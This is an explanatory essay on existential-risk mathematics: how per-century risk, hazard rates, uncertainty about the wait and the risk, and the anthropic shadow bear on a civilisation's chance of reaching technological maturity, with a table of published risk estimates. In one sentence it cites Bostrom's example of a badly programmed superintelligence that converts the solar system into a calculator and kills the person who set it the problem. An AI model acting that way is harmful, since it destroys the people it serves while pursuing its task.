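# Time to technological maturity and the risk of destruction on the way

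## What are technological maturity and a per-century risk of destruction?

A civilisation that runs some risk of destruction in every century is less likely to reach an advanced stage of technology the longer the journey takes. Suppose that two civilisations each face a 10% risk per century. The first needs one more century to reach what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity, and it has a 90% chance of arriving. The second needs a hundred centuries, and its chance is about 1 in 38,000. In any given century the second civilisation is no more fragile than the first; it just has much further to go. (The 10% is a round number for arithmetic, not an estimate of the risk that humanity faces.)

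How much we can learn from this comparison about humanity, or about civilisations in general, depends on how we define technological maturity and destruction, and on whether a risk given for one century also applies to the next.

### Technological maturity and the posthuman stage

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defined a civilisation as technologically mature when its capabilities give it close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. The definition names no inventions, but examples include molecular manufacturing (the construction of objects from individual molecules by molecule-sized machines), space settlement, and enough computing power to simulate whole populations of conscious people. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) expects that superintelligent AI would help with such simulations by inventing details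 of the simulated world only when somebody inside it looked.

The "posthuman stage" is an older term, from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* A civilisation reaches this stage once it has most of the capabilities that we can already prove possible, given the laws of physics and the limits on materials and energy. The definition is about technology, although the word "posthuman" suggests altered bodies or minds.

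The two definitions differ slightly. The 2013 definition measures capabilities against the feasible maximum, while the 2003 definition measures them against what present-day science can already show to be possible. If new physics turns out to allow more, only the 2013 standard rises. "Most" capabilities is also a looser requirement than "close to the maximum". The posthuman stage is therefore, if anything, easier to reach, and a civilisation might pass it some time before full maturity. Bostrom does not dwell on the difference. In a popular essay, *The Simulation Argument*, he writes "technologically mature" where the 2003 paper has "posthuman", and in the FAQ he states the argument in one vocabulary and discusses the evidence for it in the other. Treating the two as the same stage follows his usage.

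The simulation argument is one reason to care how likely civilisations are to reach technological maturity. It implies that at least one of three things is true, without showing which: almost no civilisation at our level of development survives to become technologically mature; almost no mature civilisation is interested in running computer simulations of minds like ours; or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. Bostrom thinks there is no very strong evidence for or against any of the three, and that many of the people who find one of them obvious are overconfident.

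The length of the wait for technological maturity affects how likely the first possibility is. Bostrom's example of evidence that would favour it is the discovery of hazards so hard to avoid that they destroy practically every sufficiently advanced civilisation. If the wait is long, practically every civilisation could be destroyed even without such a hazard. The second civilisation above has a 90% chance of surviving each century it enters, yet it is almost sure to fail before reaching maturity.

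### Extinction, existential catastrophe and collapse

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The concept goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which distinguishes "terminal" disasters from "endurable" ones. Humanity can eventually recover from an endurable disaster, even if it is horrible and global. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a global dark age that eventually passes. The table below lists his four types of terminal disaster alongside recoverable collapse. The last column is an inference from his definitions.

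| Outcome | What happens | Existential catastrophe? | Does the civilisation reach maturity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable collapse | Great destruction, then rebuilding | No | Possibly, but later |
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster | Yes | No |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | Yes | No |
| Shriek | A posthuman stage arrives, but in a very narrow form of what was possible and desirable | Yes | Yes |
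| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value | Yes | Yes |

Existential catastrophe and failure to reach maturity therefore overlap but are not the same. A society that permanently loses the capacity for advanced technology has failed to reach maturity, even if its members survive. But a society that puts its powers to dreadful use after reaching maturity has still reached it. When the question is which societies reach maturity, the risk per century should include only bangs and crunches, so an estimate of existential risk that covers all four kinds is somewhat too high.

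The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, models every existential risk as a risk of human extinction, partly because the other kinds complicate the mathematics. This simplification does little harm here, because a crunch prevents technological maturity as permanently as a bang does. The same term in the model can represent both.

One of Bostrom's cases is hard to classify. His list of bangs includes a badly programmed superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Humanity has perished, but something that came from Earth now has a degree of control over nature that looks much like technological maturity. Whether this catastrophe counts as a failure to reach technological maturity depends on whether we define such a successor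 as the same civilisation.

A civilisation that collapses and recovers can still reach technological maturity, but it will take longer. *High risk, low reward*, a later paper by Thorstad, opens with two scenarios from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Thorstad writes that recovery from the first would take centuries. If it took three, and the risk during them stayed at 10% per century, the survivors' chance of eventually reaching maturity would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of what it would have been without the setback. The war would therefore reduce that chance by more than a quarter, even though it is not an existential catastrophe. The 10% figure might also be wrong for a society in ruins. Bostrom leaves open whether people living in stone-age conditions would be any more resilient to extinction than other animals.

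Well-known estimates differ in which of these outcomes they refer to. Thorstad cites three side by side: the philosopher Toby Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, the figure from a 2008 conference in Oxford is for human extinction, and the astronomer Martin Rees's figure is for the collapse of civilisation. If most collapses ended in recovery, Rees's figure could be high while the risk of never reaching maturity was low.

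### Per-century risk and cumulative risk

A per-century risk, written *r*, is the probability that a civilisation perishes in a given century if it has survived to the start of that century. If *r* is 10% for a thousand civilisations, 100 die in the first century, 90 of the remaining 900 die in the second, and 81 of the remaining 810 die in the third. A civilisation's chance of dying in the third century is therefore 8.1% when measured from the start of the first, but 10% once it has survived the first two.

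After three centuries, 729 of the thousand remain, so the cumulative risk, meaning the probability of perishing at some point in the interval, is 27.1%. Adding 10% for each century would give 30%, a slight overestimate, and after eleven centuries it would give an impossible 110%. The century is only a convenient unit. If the danger is spread evenly over the years, a risk of 10% per century is the same as a risk of about 1 in 950 per year.

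*Survival Strategies* (2008), a mathematical paper on how things such as stored data might last indefinitely, gives each year its own conditional probability of survival, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The chance of surviving all the years is the product of these probabilities. This notation doesn't assume that the risk is the same every year.

Confusing cumulative risk with the risk per century can make an enormous change look tiny. Thorstad, who calls the risk in a single century or other unit of time "period risk", takes an example from Bostrom's 2013 paper. Suppose that Earth has a steady population of a billion people for the next billion years, which comes to about 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom reasoned that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth at least 10⁸ lives in expectation. Thorstad replies that this holds only if the reduction is in cumulative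 risk, over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million; solving his equation gives 1.8, which doesn't affect his point.) Many writers on the subject accept estimates for the present century that are roughly a hundred thousand times higher, so achieving Bostrom's reduction would require an enormous fall in the risk per century.

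The chance of reaching technological maturity is one minus the cumulative risk of destruction before then, but people usually argue about the risk for a single period, such as a century. Calculating the cumulative risk from the risk per period also requires an estimate of how long it will take to reach maturity.

Bostrom treats existential risk, and so *r*, as a degree of belief based on the evidence available at the time. He counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because people then could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have done so. This sense of probability is the relevant one for a civilisation weighing its own prospects. But the first possibility in the simulation argument concerns how many civilisations in fact fail, and a 10% degree of belief does not settle that. It is consistent with a universe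 in which one civilisation in ten dies during a century like ours, and also with one in which all civilisations meet the same danger, with a 10% chance that it kills them all and a 90% chance that it kills none.

### Risk this century and risk in every century

Ord's estimate, probably the best known, is a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the single period up to 2100. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) used "existential risk pessimism" for the view that per-century risk is very high, and cited Ord and others as holding it. He argued that such high estimates tend to weaken the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority, although most people would expect the opposite.

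A reader objected that the people he cited had estimated the risk for this century only. They had not claimed that the risk would be the same in every later century, and the reader doubted that they believed it. Ord's book *The Precipice* supports the objection, since Ord puts the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe at about one half. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of having survived would drop below one half within four centuries and keep falling towards zero.

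Thorstad accepted that the wording was misleading. Read strictly, it excluded the view, held by many pessimists, that risk is high now and will later fall. He explained that in a first draft he had tried defining pessimism by the level of risk in this century, but had repeated the assumption of constant risk so often that the paper became clumsy.

*High risk, low reward* separates two claims. It defines pessimism as the view that existential risk this century is very high, say 20%. It treats the claim that risk keeps the same value *r* in all later centuries as a separate assumption, part of a Simple Model whose assumptions it describes as restrictive. The paper also sets out an alternative, the time of perils hypothesis, which it traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, risk remains high for a limited number of centuries and then, if humanity survives them, drops to a low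 level. Constant risk and the time of perils hypothesis are both compatible with the same figure for this century.

Two civilisations can face the same risk this century but have very different chances of reaching technological maturity. Suppose each faces a 10% risk of destruction this century and needs a hundred centuries to reach maturity. If the risk stays at 10% per century, the chance of reaching maturity is 1 in 38,000, as in the opening example. If it stays at 10% for three centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century for the remaining ninety-seven, the chance is about 72%. A survey covering only the risk before 2100 would record 10% for both.

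## How does the chance of reaching maturity fall with the number of centuries?

### A known risk and a known wait

If the risk of destruction is *r* in every century, a civilisation survives *n* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Each century removes the same proportion of the remaining chance, so the largest falls come first. At a risk of 10% per century, the second century lowers the chance of survival by nine percentage points, while the fiftieth lowers it by only about 0.06 of a point because the civilisation has almost certainly perished by then.

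Maturity could also arrive partway through a century, so we need a continuous version of the formula. If we divide a wait of *T* centuries into *N* equal intervals, each with a risk of λ*T*/*N*, where λ is the hazard rate per century, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − λ*T*/*N*)^*N*. This approaches exp(−λ*T*) as the intervals get shorter. The two formulas agree when exp(−λ) = 1 − *r*, or λ = −ln(1 − *r*). A risk of 1% per century corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.01005, and a risk of 10% to a hazard rate of 0.1054.

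In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with lifespans, the chance of survival falls exponentially with the area under a graph of the hazard rate over time (Ord 2023, *The Lindy Effect*). In the special case of a constant hazard rate λ, the graph is a flat line, and the area under it up to time *T* is a rectangle of area λ*T*.

The table below applies the formula to four levels of risk. The figures are calculated from these assumed risks and are not forecasts. The bottom row assumes that every later century carries the same one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for the period up to 2100.

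| Risk per century | 1 century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | Wait that leaves an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 centuries |
| 1% | 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 centuries |
| 10% | 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | 6.6 centuries |
| 1/6 | 83.3% | 16.2% | 1 in 83 million | about 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.8 centuries |

The last column is ln 2/λ, the wait at which exp(−λ*T*) equals one half.

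Some entries are almost the same because the chance of reaching maturity depends only on the product of the hazard rate and the wait, λ*T*. The chance is about 37% for 1,000 centuries at 0.1% per century and for 100 centuries at 1%, and 35% for ten centuries at 10%. It is 90% when λ*T* is 0.1, 37% when λ*T* is 1, and about 1 in 22,000 when λ*T* is 10.

Halving the wait therefore does exactly as much good as halving the hazard rate. Either change replaces the chance by its square root. A civilisation that must wait 100 centuries at 10% has a chance of 1 in 38,000. If it had to wait only 50, its chance would be 1 in 194, and it would be the same if the wait stayed at 100 centuries and the hazard rate fell by half. (Halving the hazard rate means cutting the risk per century to about 5.1%, not 5%, because λ and *r* differ slightly.)

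The gain in percentage points from halving either the risk per century or the wait depends on a civilisation's starting chance of reaching maturity. The gain is greatest when that chance is one in four, which rises to one in two. At a risk of 10% per century, a civilisation has a one in four chance if its wait is about 13 centuries. If its wait is 100 centuries, halving either quantity adds only half a percentage point.

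If several independent dangers act at once, their hazard rates add. Thorstad splits the risk per century into the risk of a biological catastrophe and the risk of everything else, to show that work on one danger achieves less when the others are large. Eliminating one danger likewise adds less to the chance of reaching maturity when the others are large. Suppose biological catastrophe contributes one percentage point to a total risk of 10% per century. Eliminating it would triple the chance of surviving 100 centuries, but only from 1 in 38,000 to about 1 in 12,500. If the total risk were 2%, eliminating the same one-point danger would raise the chance from 13% to 37%.

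The timing of such work matters too. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an internal paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, applies to humanity the survival curves that actuaries use for individuals. The paper expresses doubt that we know enough for a sensible mortality table, but concludes that we should reduce "state risks" as early as possible. These risks accumulate with the time spent in a condition, such as the risk of nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist. A lasting cut in a state risk lowers the hazard rate in every remaining century, so an early cut reduces the product λ*T* more than a late one.

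Thorstad's calculations also give the average number of centuries a civilisation completes before it perishes. If the risk of destruction is *r* per century, adding up the chances of surviving one, two, three and more centuries gives (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 99 centuries at 1%, nine at 10% and four at 20%. In Bostrom's billion-year example, a risk of 20% per century reduces the expected number of future lives from 10¹⁶ to about four billion. How long the planet stays habitable hardly affects that figure.

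### When the wait is uncertain

Nobody knows how many centuries humanity needs to reach maturity, so the correct method is to work out the chance of survival for each possible wait and average those chances, weighted by how likely each wait is. Putting only the best estimate of the wait into exp(−λ*T*) can give far too low an answer.

Suppose that maturity arrives at random, with the same probability in every century, after an average wait of *m* centuries. The civilisation is then in a race between two random events. In any short interval, maturity arrives at a rate of 1/*m* and destruction at a rate of λ. The chance that maturity comes first is its share of the combined rate:

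(1/*m*) / (1/*m* + λ) = 1/(1 + λ*m*)

With a 10% risk of destruction per century and a random wait that averages 100 centuries, the chance of reaching maturity is 1/11.5, or about 9%. That is more than 3,000 times the 0.003% chance for a wait of exactly 100 centuries at the same risk.

Nearly all the difference comes from cases where maturity arrives early. The wait has an almost 10% chance of being shorter than ten centuries, and a civilisation has a fair chance of surviving that long. In this model, 68% of the civilisations that reach maturity do so within ten centuries, and 90% do so within twenty. The wait has a 37% chance of being longer than 100 centuries, but waits that long account for only about one success in 100,000.

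Shortening the wait by some number of centuries helps more than lengthening it by the same number hurts, because the survival curve gets flatter with time. Any spread in the wait therefore raises the chance of success, provided that the average wait stays the same and the wait is independent of the hazard rate. The size of the effect depends on whether the spread includes short waits. If the wait is equally likely to be 90 or 110 centuries, the chance is 0.004%, only slightly higher than for a fixed wait of 100. If it is equally likely to be 10 or 190 centuries, the chance is 17%.

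Assuming that maturity arrives at random gives a generous estimate of the chance of reaching it, because it makes maturity as likely in the coming century as in any later one. Technology often has to develop in stages. If maturity requires *k* breakthroughs in sequence, each arriving at random after an average of *m*/*k* centuries, the civilisation must survive until the last one, and its chance of doing so is (1 + λ*m*/*k*)^(−*k*). With an average total wait of 100 centuries and a risk of 10% per century, the chance is 2.5% for two breakthroughs and 0.075% for ten. As the number of breakthroughs grows, the total wait becomes more predictable and the chance approaches the 0.003% of a fixed wait.

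If the risk of destruction is 10% per century, a forecast that maturity will take 100 centuries on average is compatible with chances of reaching it that differ by a factor of thousands. A forecast of how likely maturity is within the next ten or twenty centuries would be more useful.

### When the risk is uncertain

Estimates of *r* vary widely, and uncertainty about *r* has a similar effect. Suppose the risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% per century. Over 100 centuries, a civilisation would have a 90% chance of surviving at the lower risk and about 1 chance in 5 billion at the higher one, so its overall chance of surviving would be 45%. If we averaged the risks instead, we would get about 10% per century and a survival chance of 0.003%.

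The 45% is a degree of belief. The civilisation is either fairly safe or almost certainly doomed, and the figure is 45% mostly because we consider the two cases equally likely. Replacing a firm estimate of 10% with this uncertain one does not make the civilisation any safer.

Economists have worked on the same mathematics, with interest rates in place of hazard rates. At a constant interest rate *r*, a dollar received after *t* years is worth exp(−*rt*) dollars today, just as a civilisation with a hazard rate of λ has a chance of exp(−λ*T*) of lasting *T* centuries. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked which interest rate to use for the distant future when nobody knows the right one. He averaged these present values, called discount factors, rather than the rates themselves, and proved that the effective interest rate then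 declines over time towards the lowest rate anyone thinks possible. This happens because compounding makes the discount factors in the high-rate scenarios so small that they contribute almost nothing to the average.

This method is not disputed for survival, because an event's overall probability is its average probability across the scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Economists have disputed whether the method is right for interest rates.

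With hazard rates, Weitzman's changing weights are the probabilities of each rate, calculated with Bayes' theorem, given that the civilisation has survived so far. Survival is more likely if the risk is low, so each century of survival is evidence for the lower risk. The table below shows how the weights change for the civilisation whose risk is either 0.1% or 20%.

| Centuries survived so far | Credence that the risk is 20% | Effective risk in the next century |
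|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.0015% | 0.1% |

The effective risk falls a hundredfold even though the true risk, whichever it is, stays constant. Ord compares this to a radioactive isotope whose half-life we do not know. The longer a sample lasts, the longer we should expect it to keep lasting, though the sample itself has not changed. He notes that survival in such a case gives us more evidence of robustness without increasing robustness itself.

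Two possible values are a crude picture of what anyone believes about the risk. A gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, allows for a whole range of hazard rates and still gives a simple formula. It has a shape *k* and a scale θ, and its mean is *k*θ. A small *k* spreads belief widely, with much of it on hazard rates near zero, and a large *k* concentrates belief around the mean. The probability density at each hazard rate λ is proportional to λ^(*k* − 1) × exp(−λ/θ). To find the chance of surviving *T* centuries, we multiply this density by exp(−λ*T*) and add up the result over all values of λ. The multiplication leaves another gamma curve, with the same shape but with the smaller scale θ/(1 + θ*T*). The total area under the new curve is the survival chance:

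*S*(*T*) = (1 + θ*T*)^(−*k*)

The new curve, rescaled to an area of one, is also the probability distribution we should assign to the hazard rate once the civilisation has survived *T* centuries. Its mean, *k*θ/(1 + θ*T*), is the effective hazard rate at that point.

If the hazard rate has a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.1054, equivalent to a risk of 10% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 8.7% for *k* = 1, 2.5% for *k* = 2 and 0.075% for *k* = 10. These figures match the results for one, two and ten breakthroughs, because only the product λ*T* matters and so uncertainty about the hazard rate has the same effect as equal uncertainty about the wait. Uncertainty about both raises the chance further. If *k* = 1 and the wait has the random form with an average of 100 centuries, the chance of reaching maturity is about 20%.

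The chance of reaching maturity also falls more slowly when the hazard rate is uncertain. With a known rate, doubling the wait squares the chance, so 1 in 38,000 becomes less than 1 in a billion. With an uncertain rate and *k* = 1, doubling the wait from 100 to 200 centuries only cuts the chance from 8.7% to 4.5%.

The formula for *k* = 1 comes from biology. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) wanted to explain why people in experiments discount rewards less and less steeply as the delay grows. If the risk of losing a reward is known and constant, the reward's value should fall exponentially with the delay, as exp(−λ*t*). Sozou showed that if the hazard rate is unknown and has an exponential distribution (the gamma distribution with *k* = 1), the value should instead fall hyperbolically, as 1/(1 + θ*t*). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting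 in Psychiatric Disorders*, a later review, illustrates the risk with an animal that stores food which a rival might steal. The same mathematics applies to a civilisation at risk of destruction.

Other researchers reached the more general result separately. Weitzman acknowledged that a 1996 working paper by O. Azfar had a very similar theoretical structure. Engineers who study component lifetimes had known the basic fact for much longer. According to *A new lifetime model with decreasing failure rate* (2010), Proschan proved in 1963 that a mixture of components with different constant failure rates always has a falling failure rate. Weitzman later used the name "gamma discounting" for an approach in which the interest rate declines as a simple function of time, and he extended it in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (2009).

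All these optimistic results require some credence in very low hazard rates. Ord works through the case in which every rate from zero up to a maximum is equally likely. If the maximum is 0.2 per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 5%, compared with 0.005% for a known rate of 0.1. He also points out that if we are certain the rate exceeds some positive minimum, the chance of survival eventually goes back to falling exponentially. A minimum can matter even within the first 100 centuries. If we spread our belief evenly over rates from 0.05 to 0.15, the average is still 0.1, but the chance of surviving 100 centuries is only 0.07%. Uncertainty about the rate therefore adds little to the chance of survival if we are sure the rate is high.

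### What a chance of very long survival implies for each century

Rearranging the formula gives the constant hazard rate a civilisation needs to have a chance *S* of surviving *T* centuries, λ = ln(1/*S*)/*T*. For a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving a billion years, this gives Thorstad's limit of about two in a million per century. An even chance of lasting that long would require a risk of about one in 14 million per century. That chance is fifty million times higher, but the risk needs to be only 27 times lower, because it depends on the logarithm of the chance. The length of time matters far more, because the required risk is inversely proportional to it.

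A civilization can face a much higher risk of destruction per century and still reach maturity if that takes thousands of years rather than a billion. For an even chance of surviving 100 centuries, the risk must be at most about 0.7% per century. For a 10% chance it can be 2.3%, and for a 1% chance 4.5%.

Thorstad's figures assume that the risk is the same in every century, and readers questioned this when Eevee and Thorstad (2023) posted *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* on a forum. One reader, Dan Keys, asked whether the required risk was some kind of average over ten million centuries. He found it clearer to divide the future into two stages. In his example, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the billion years, so its overall chance is one in a million. To raise that by 10⁻⁸, people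 alive today would need to increase the chance of surviving the first thousand years from 1% to 1.01%. This is a far smaller task than reducing the risk in every century by a factor of a hundred thousand.

Keys's example still includes a very low risk later. A 0.01% chance of surviving almost ten million centuries requires an average hazard rate of about one in a million per century. Thorstad's arithmetic still applies to Keys's two stages, but the present generation does not have to bring about the low later risk if that risk will be low anyway.

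Thorstad replied that treating a constant rate as an average is probably fine if the risk varies little between centuries, but not if it varies a lot. He added that if most of the danger comes early, using the average risk makes the future look more valuable than it is, because fewer people live before a catastrophe than the average implies. Using the average risk also overstates the chance of surviving to the end, even though that chance is the product of each century's survival probability and so doesn't depend on the order of the risks. Suppose one century carries a risk of 90% and nine others carry 0.1% each. The average is 9.1%, which suggests a 39% chance of surviving all ten, but the true chance is 10%. Averaging the hazard rates λ gives the right answer because, unlike the risks *r*, they add up over time.

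Uncertainty about a constant risk creates a different difficulty for Thorstad's argument. Someone might be almost sure that the risk is 20% per century but give a one-in-a-million credence to its being 10⁻⁸. They should then put humanity's chance of surviving a billion years at about nine in ten million, far above Bostrom's 10⁻⁸, and still expect a 20% risk this century. So a person can accept a small chance of very long survival without thinking that the risk is probably low. In reply to another part of Keys's comment, Thorstad says that assigning probabilities to models is no substitute for arguing for them. That reply applies here too, because the result depends on the one-in-a-million credence, which would need a defence.

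### When centuries are not independent

The formula (1 − *r*)ⁿ assumes that the centuries are independent only in using the same *r* for each one, because we then assume that we learn nothing about future risk from having survived so far. Multiplying the chances of surviving each century does not require independence, because each century's risk is already conditional on survival up to that century.

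An unknown but constant risk violates this assumption. Whether a risk that varies over time also violates it depends on how long each level lasts. Take the two levels of 0.1% and 20% again, and suppose one is drawn at random. If there is a new draw every century, surviving one century is no evidence about the risk in the next, and the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 0.003%, the same as for a constant risk of 10%. The chance rises to 0.25% with a draw every ten centuries and 23% with a draw every fifty. With a single draw at the start, it is again 45%.

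Weitzman noted a similar limit to his result. If interest rates drift very slowly back towards a long-run average, his argument holds for distant centuries but fails for still more distant millennia. For his argument to apply to a civilisation, the uncertainty must therefore be about something that persists throughout the wait, such as how easily an advanced society can destroy itself. Uncertainty about conditions that come and go, such as relations between great powers, mostly averages out over a hundred centuries.

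The formulas for uncertain quantities are also wrong if the risk and the wait are connected, because they treat the two as unrelated. Suppose the wait is equally likely to be 10 or 190 centuries, and the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20% per century. If the risk is unrelated to the wait, the chance of reaching maturity is 29%. If the short wait always comes with the high risk, perhaps because rapid technological progress is also dangerous, the chance drops to 13%. If the short wait always comes with the low risk, perhaps because competent societies are both faster and safer, it rises to 45%. The average wait is 100 centuries and the average risk is 10.5% per century in all three cases.

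## How large is the risk per century?

### What humanity's survival implies about natural hazards

Humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for about two thousand centuries, which limits how dangerous natural hazards can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this survival record to estimate an upper limit on the rate of extinction from natural causes. The survival record reflects even hazards that nobody has discovered yet, which would be left out if we added up the probabilities of known hazards.

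They assume a constant extinction rate μ per year, so a species lasts *t* years with probability exp(−μ*t*), the same formula as for a civilisation waiting *T* centuries. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so they set *t* at 200,000. If the natural risk had been 1% per century, our species would have had about 1 chance in 540 million of lasting that long, so we can safely rule out a rate that high. Lower rates are harder to exclude, so the bound depends on how improbable a survival record we will accept and on when we start counting. The table converts the paper's annual bounds to risks per century.

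| Start of the record | Length in years | Risk at which the record had a 1 in 10 chance | Risk at which it had a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 0.073% | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.039% | 0.23% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.012% | 0.07% |

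The top row corresponds to the paper's most cautious bounds, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 per year. The lower rows are tighter, but they assume that earlier members of our lineage faced the same risks as we do. If the risk varied over time, the bounds apply to its average.

The probability that the true risk is below a "1 in 10" bound depends partly on how plausible each rate seemed before we looked at the record. It is 90% if every rate seemed equally plausible, but may differ otherwise.

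### The anthropic shadow

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom object to inferring a low risk from past survival. Nobody can observe that their own species has died out, so every observer finds an unbroken record of survival, whether the hazards were mild or the ancestors were lucky. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to argue that this leads us to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called the effect the "anthropic shadow" in the title of a 2010 paper.

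Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that the effect exists and calculate its size. They suppose that early humans had to pass a further step, such as the origin of language, writing or science, before they could study their own past. They then calculate how likely the 200,000-year record is at each extinction rate, given that humanity passed this step before it died out.

If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the shadow weakens the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. In the limit of an extremely slow step, the likelihood exp(−μ*t*) becomes (1 + μ*t*)exp(−μ*t*). This raises the 1 in 10 bound from 0.12% to 0.19% per century, and the 1 in a million bound from 0.69% to 0.83%. The effect is small because, at a high extinction rate, only humans who passed the step unusually early would survive to observe their record. Suppose a typical human species died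 out after 1,000 years, while the step took a million years on average. The few species that passed it in time would have done so after about 1,000 years, so they would observe a record of about that length, not 200,000 years.

This reply fails if the step cannot come early. If humans needed exactly 195,000 years to develop science, every surviving species would have a record at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years of ours would be evidence about the extinction rate.

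The paper argues that such a rigid timetable is implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million by the paper's formula, although the paper itself gives 1 in 200 million. Anyone who thinks humanity survived against those odds has to explain why an early start to science would have been even less likely. The paper adds that some African communities were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because art and tools are a long way from science, which no community developed early.

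Other species provide a better check, because their survival has little to do with whether we exist to study them. The highest cited fossil-based estimate of the extinction rate for mammals is equivalent to 0.018% per century. The median species of hominin, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, lasted about 620,000 years, which implies a risk of about 0.016% per century. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after the largest of the past two million years.

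A disaster that destroyed the whole planet, such as vacuum collapse, would leave no other species to check. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. Tegmark and Bostrom derived an upper limit on how often such disasters happen that observer selection does not bias. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list vacuum collapse as rarer than once in a billion years, or less than 1 in 10 million per century.

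The anthropic shadow therefore weakens the bound only slightly. A more serious limitation of the bound is that it covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the field, cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the estimate leaves out how old threats interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. Air travel could spread a natural disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bound also concerns only extinction, so it does not limit the risk of natural disasters that would leave survivors permanently unable to rebuild.

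The risk of extinction from natural causes alone is probably below about 0.1% per century, and perhaps near 0.01%. If the background risk is near 10% per century, almost all of it must come from human activity.

### Estimates of the total risk

Human-made hazards have no comparable record. To illustrate how they could exceed the natural bound, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the lower of Kennedy's odds would imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious natural bound. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and 1962 was not a typical year.

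Almost every published figure for the total risk is a judgement. Aird (2020) collected many of them in a public database, including those of Rees, Ord and the philosopher John Leslie. Another well-known number comes from the Stern Review, a 2006 British report on the economics of climate change. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the guesses of participants at the Oxford conference. The most elaborate exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which compared experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

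The table converts each figure to a full century on the assumption that the risk is constant over the period it covers.

| Estimate | Published figure | Per century | Outcome covered | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | At least 30% over five centuries | 6.9% or more | Extinction | One author's judgement |
| Rees, 2003 | At least 50% by 2100 | 51% or more | End of present civilisation | One author's judgement |
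| Stern Review, 2006 | 0.1% per year | 9.5% | Extinction | Assumption in an economic model |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% by 2100 | 20% | Extinction | Median of an informal survey |
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 over a hundred years | 17% | Existential catastrophe | One author's judgement |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% by 2100 | 7.7% | Extinction | Median after debate |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% by 2100 | 1.3% | Extinction | Median after debate |

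Leslie put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 percent", and Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving this century at "no better than fifty-fifty".

The Stern Review discounted the welfare of future people at a rate of 0.1% because they might never exist. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum post, describes this figure as an upper-bound modelling assumption. Aird leaves it out of his database because it was not meant as an estimate, and it should carry no weight as evidence about the size of the risk.

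Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take their survey "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, which would raise the medians if some respondents left a blank to mean zero. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to be more worried about them than most.

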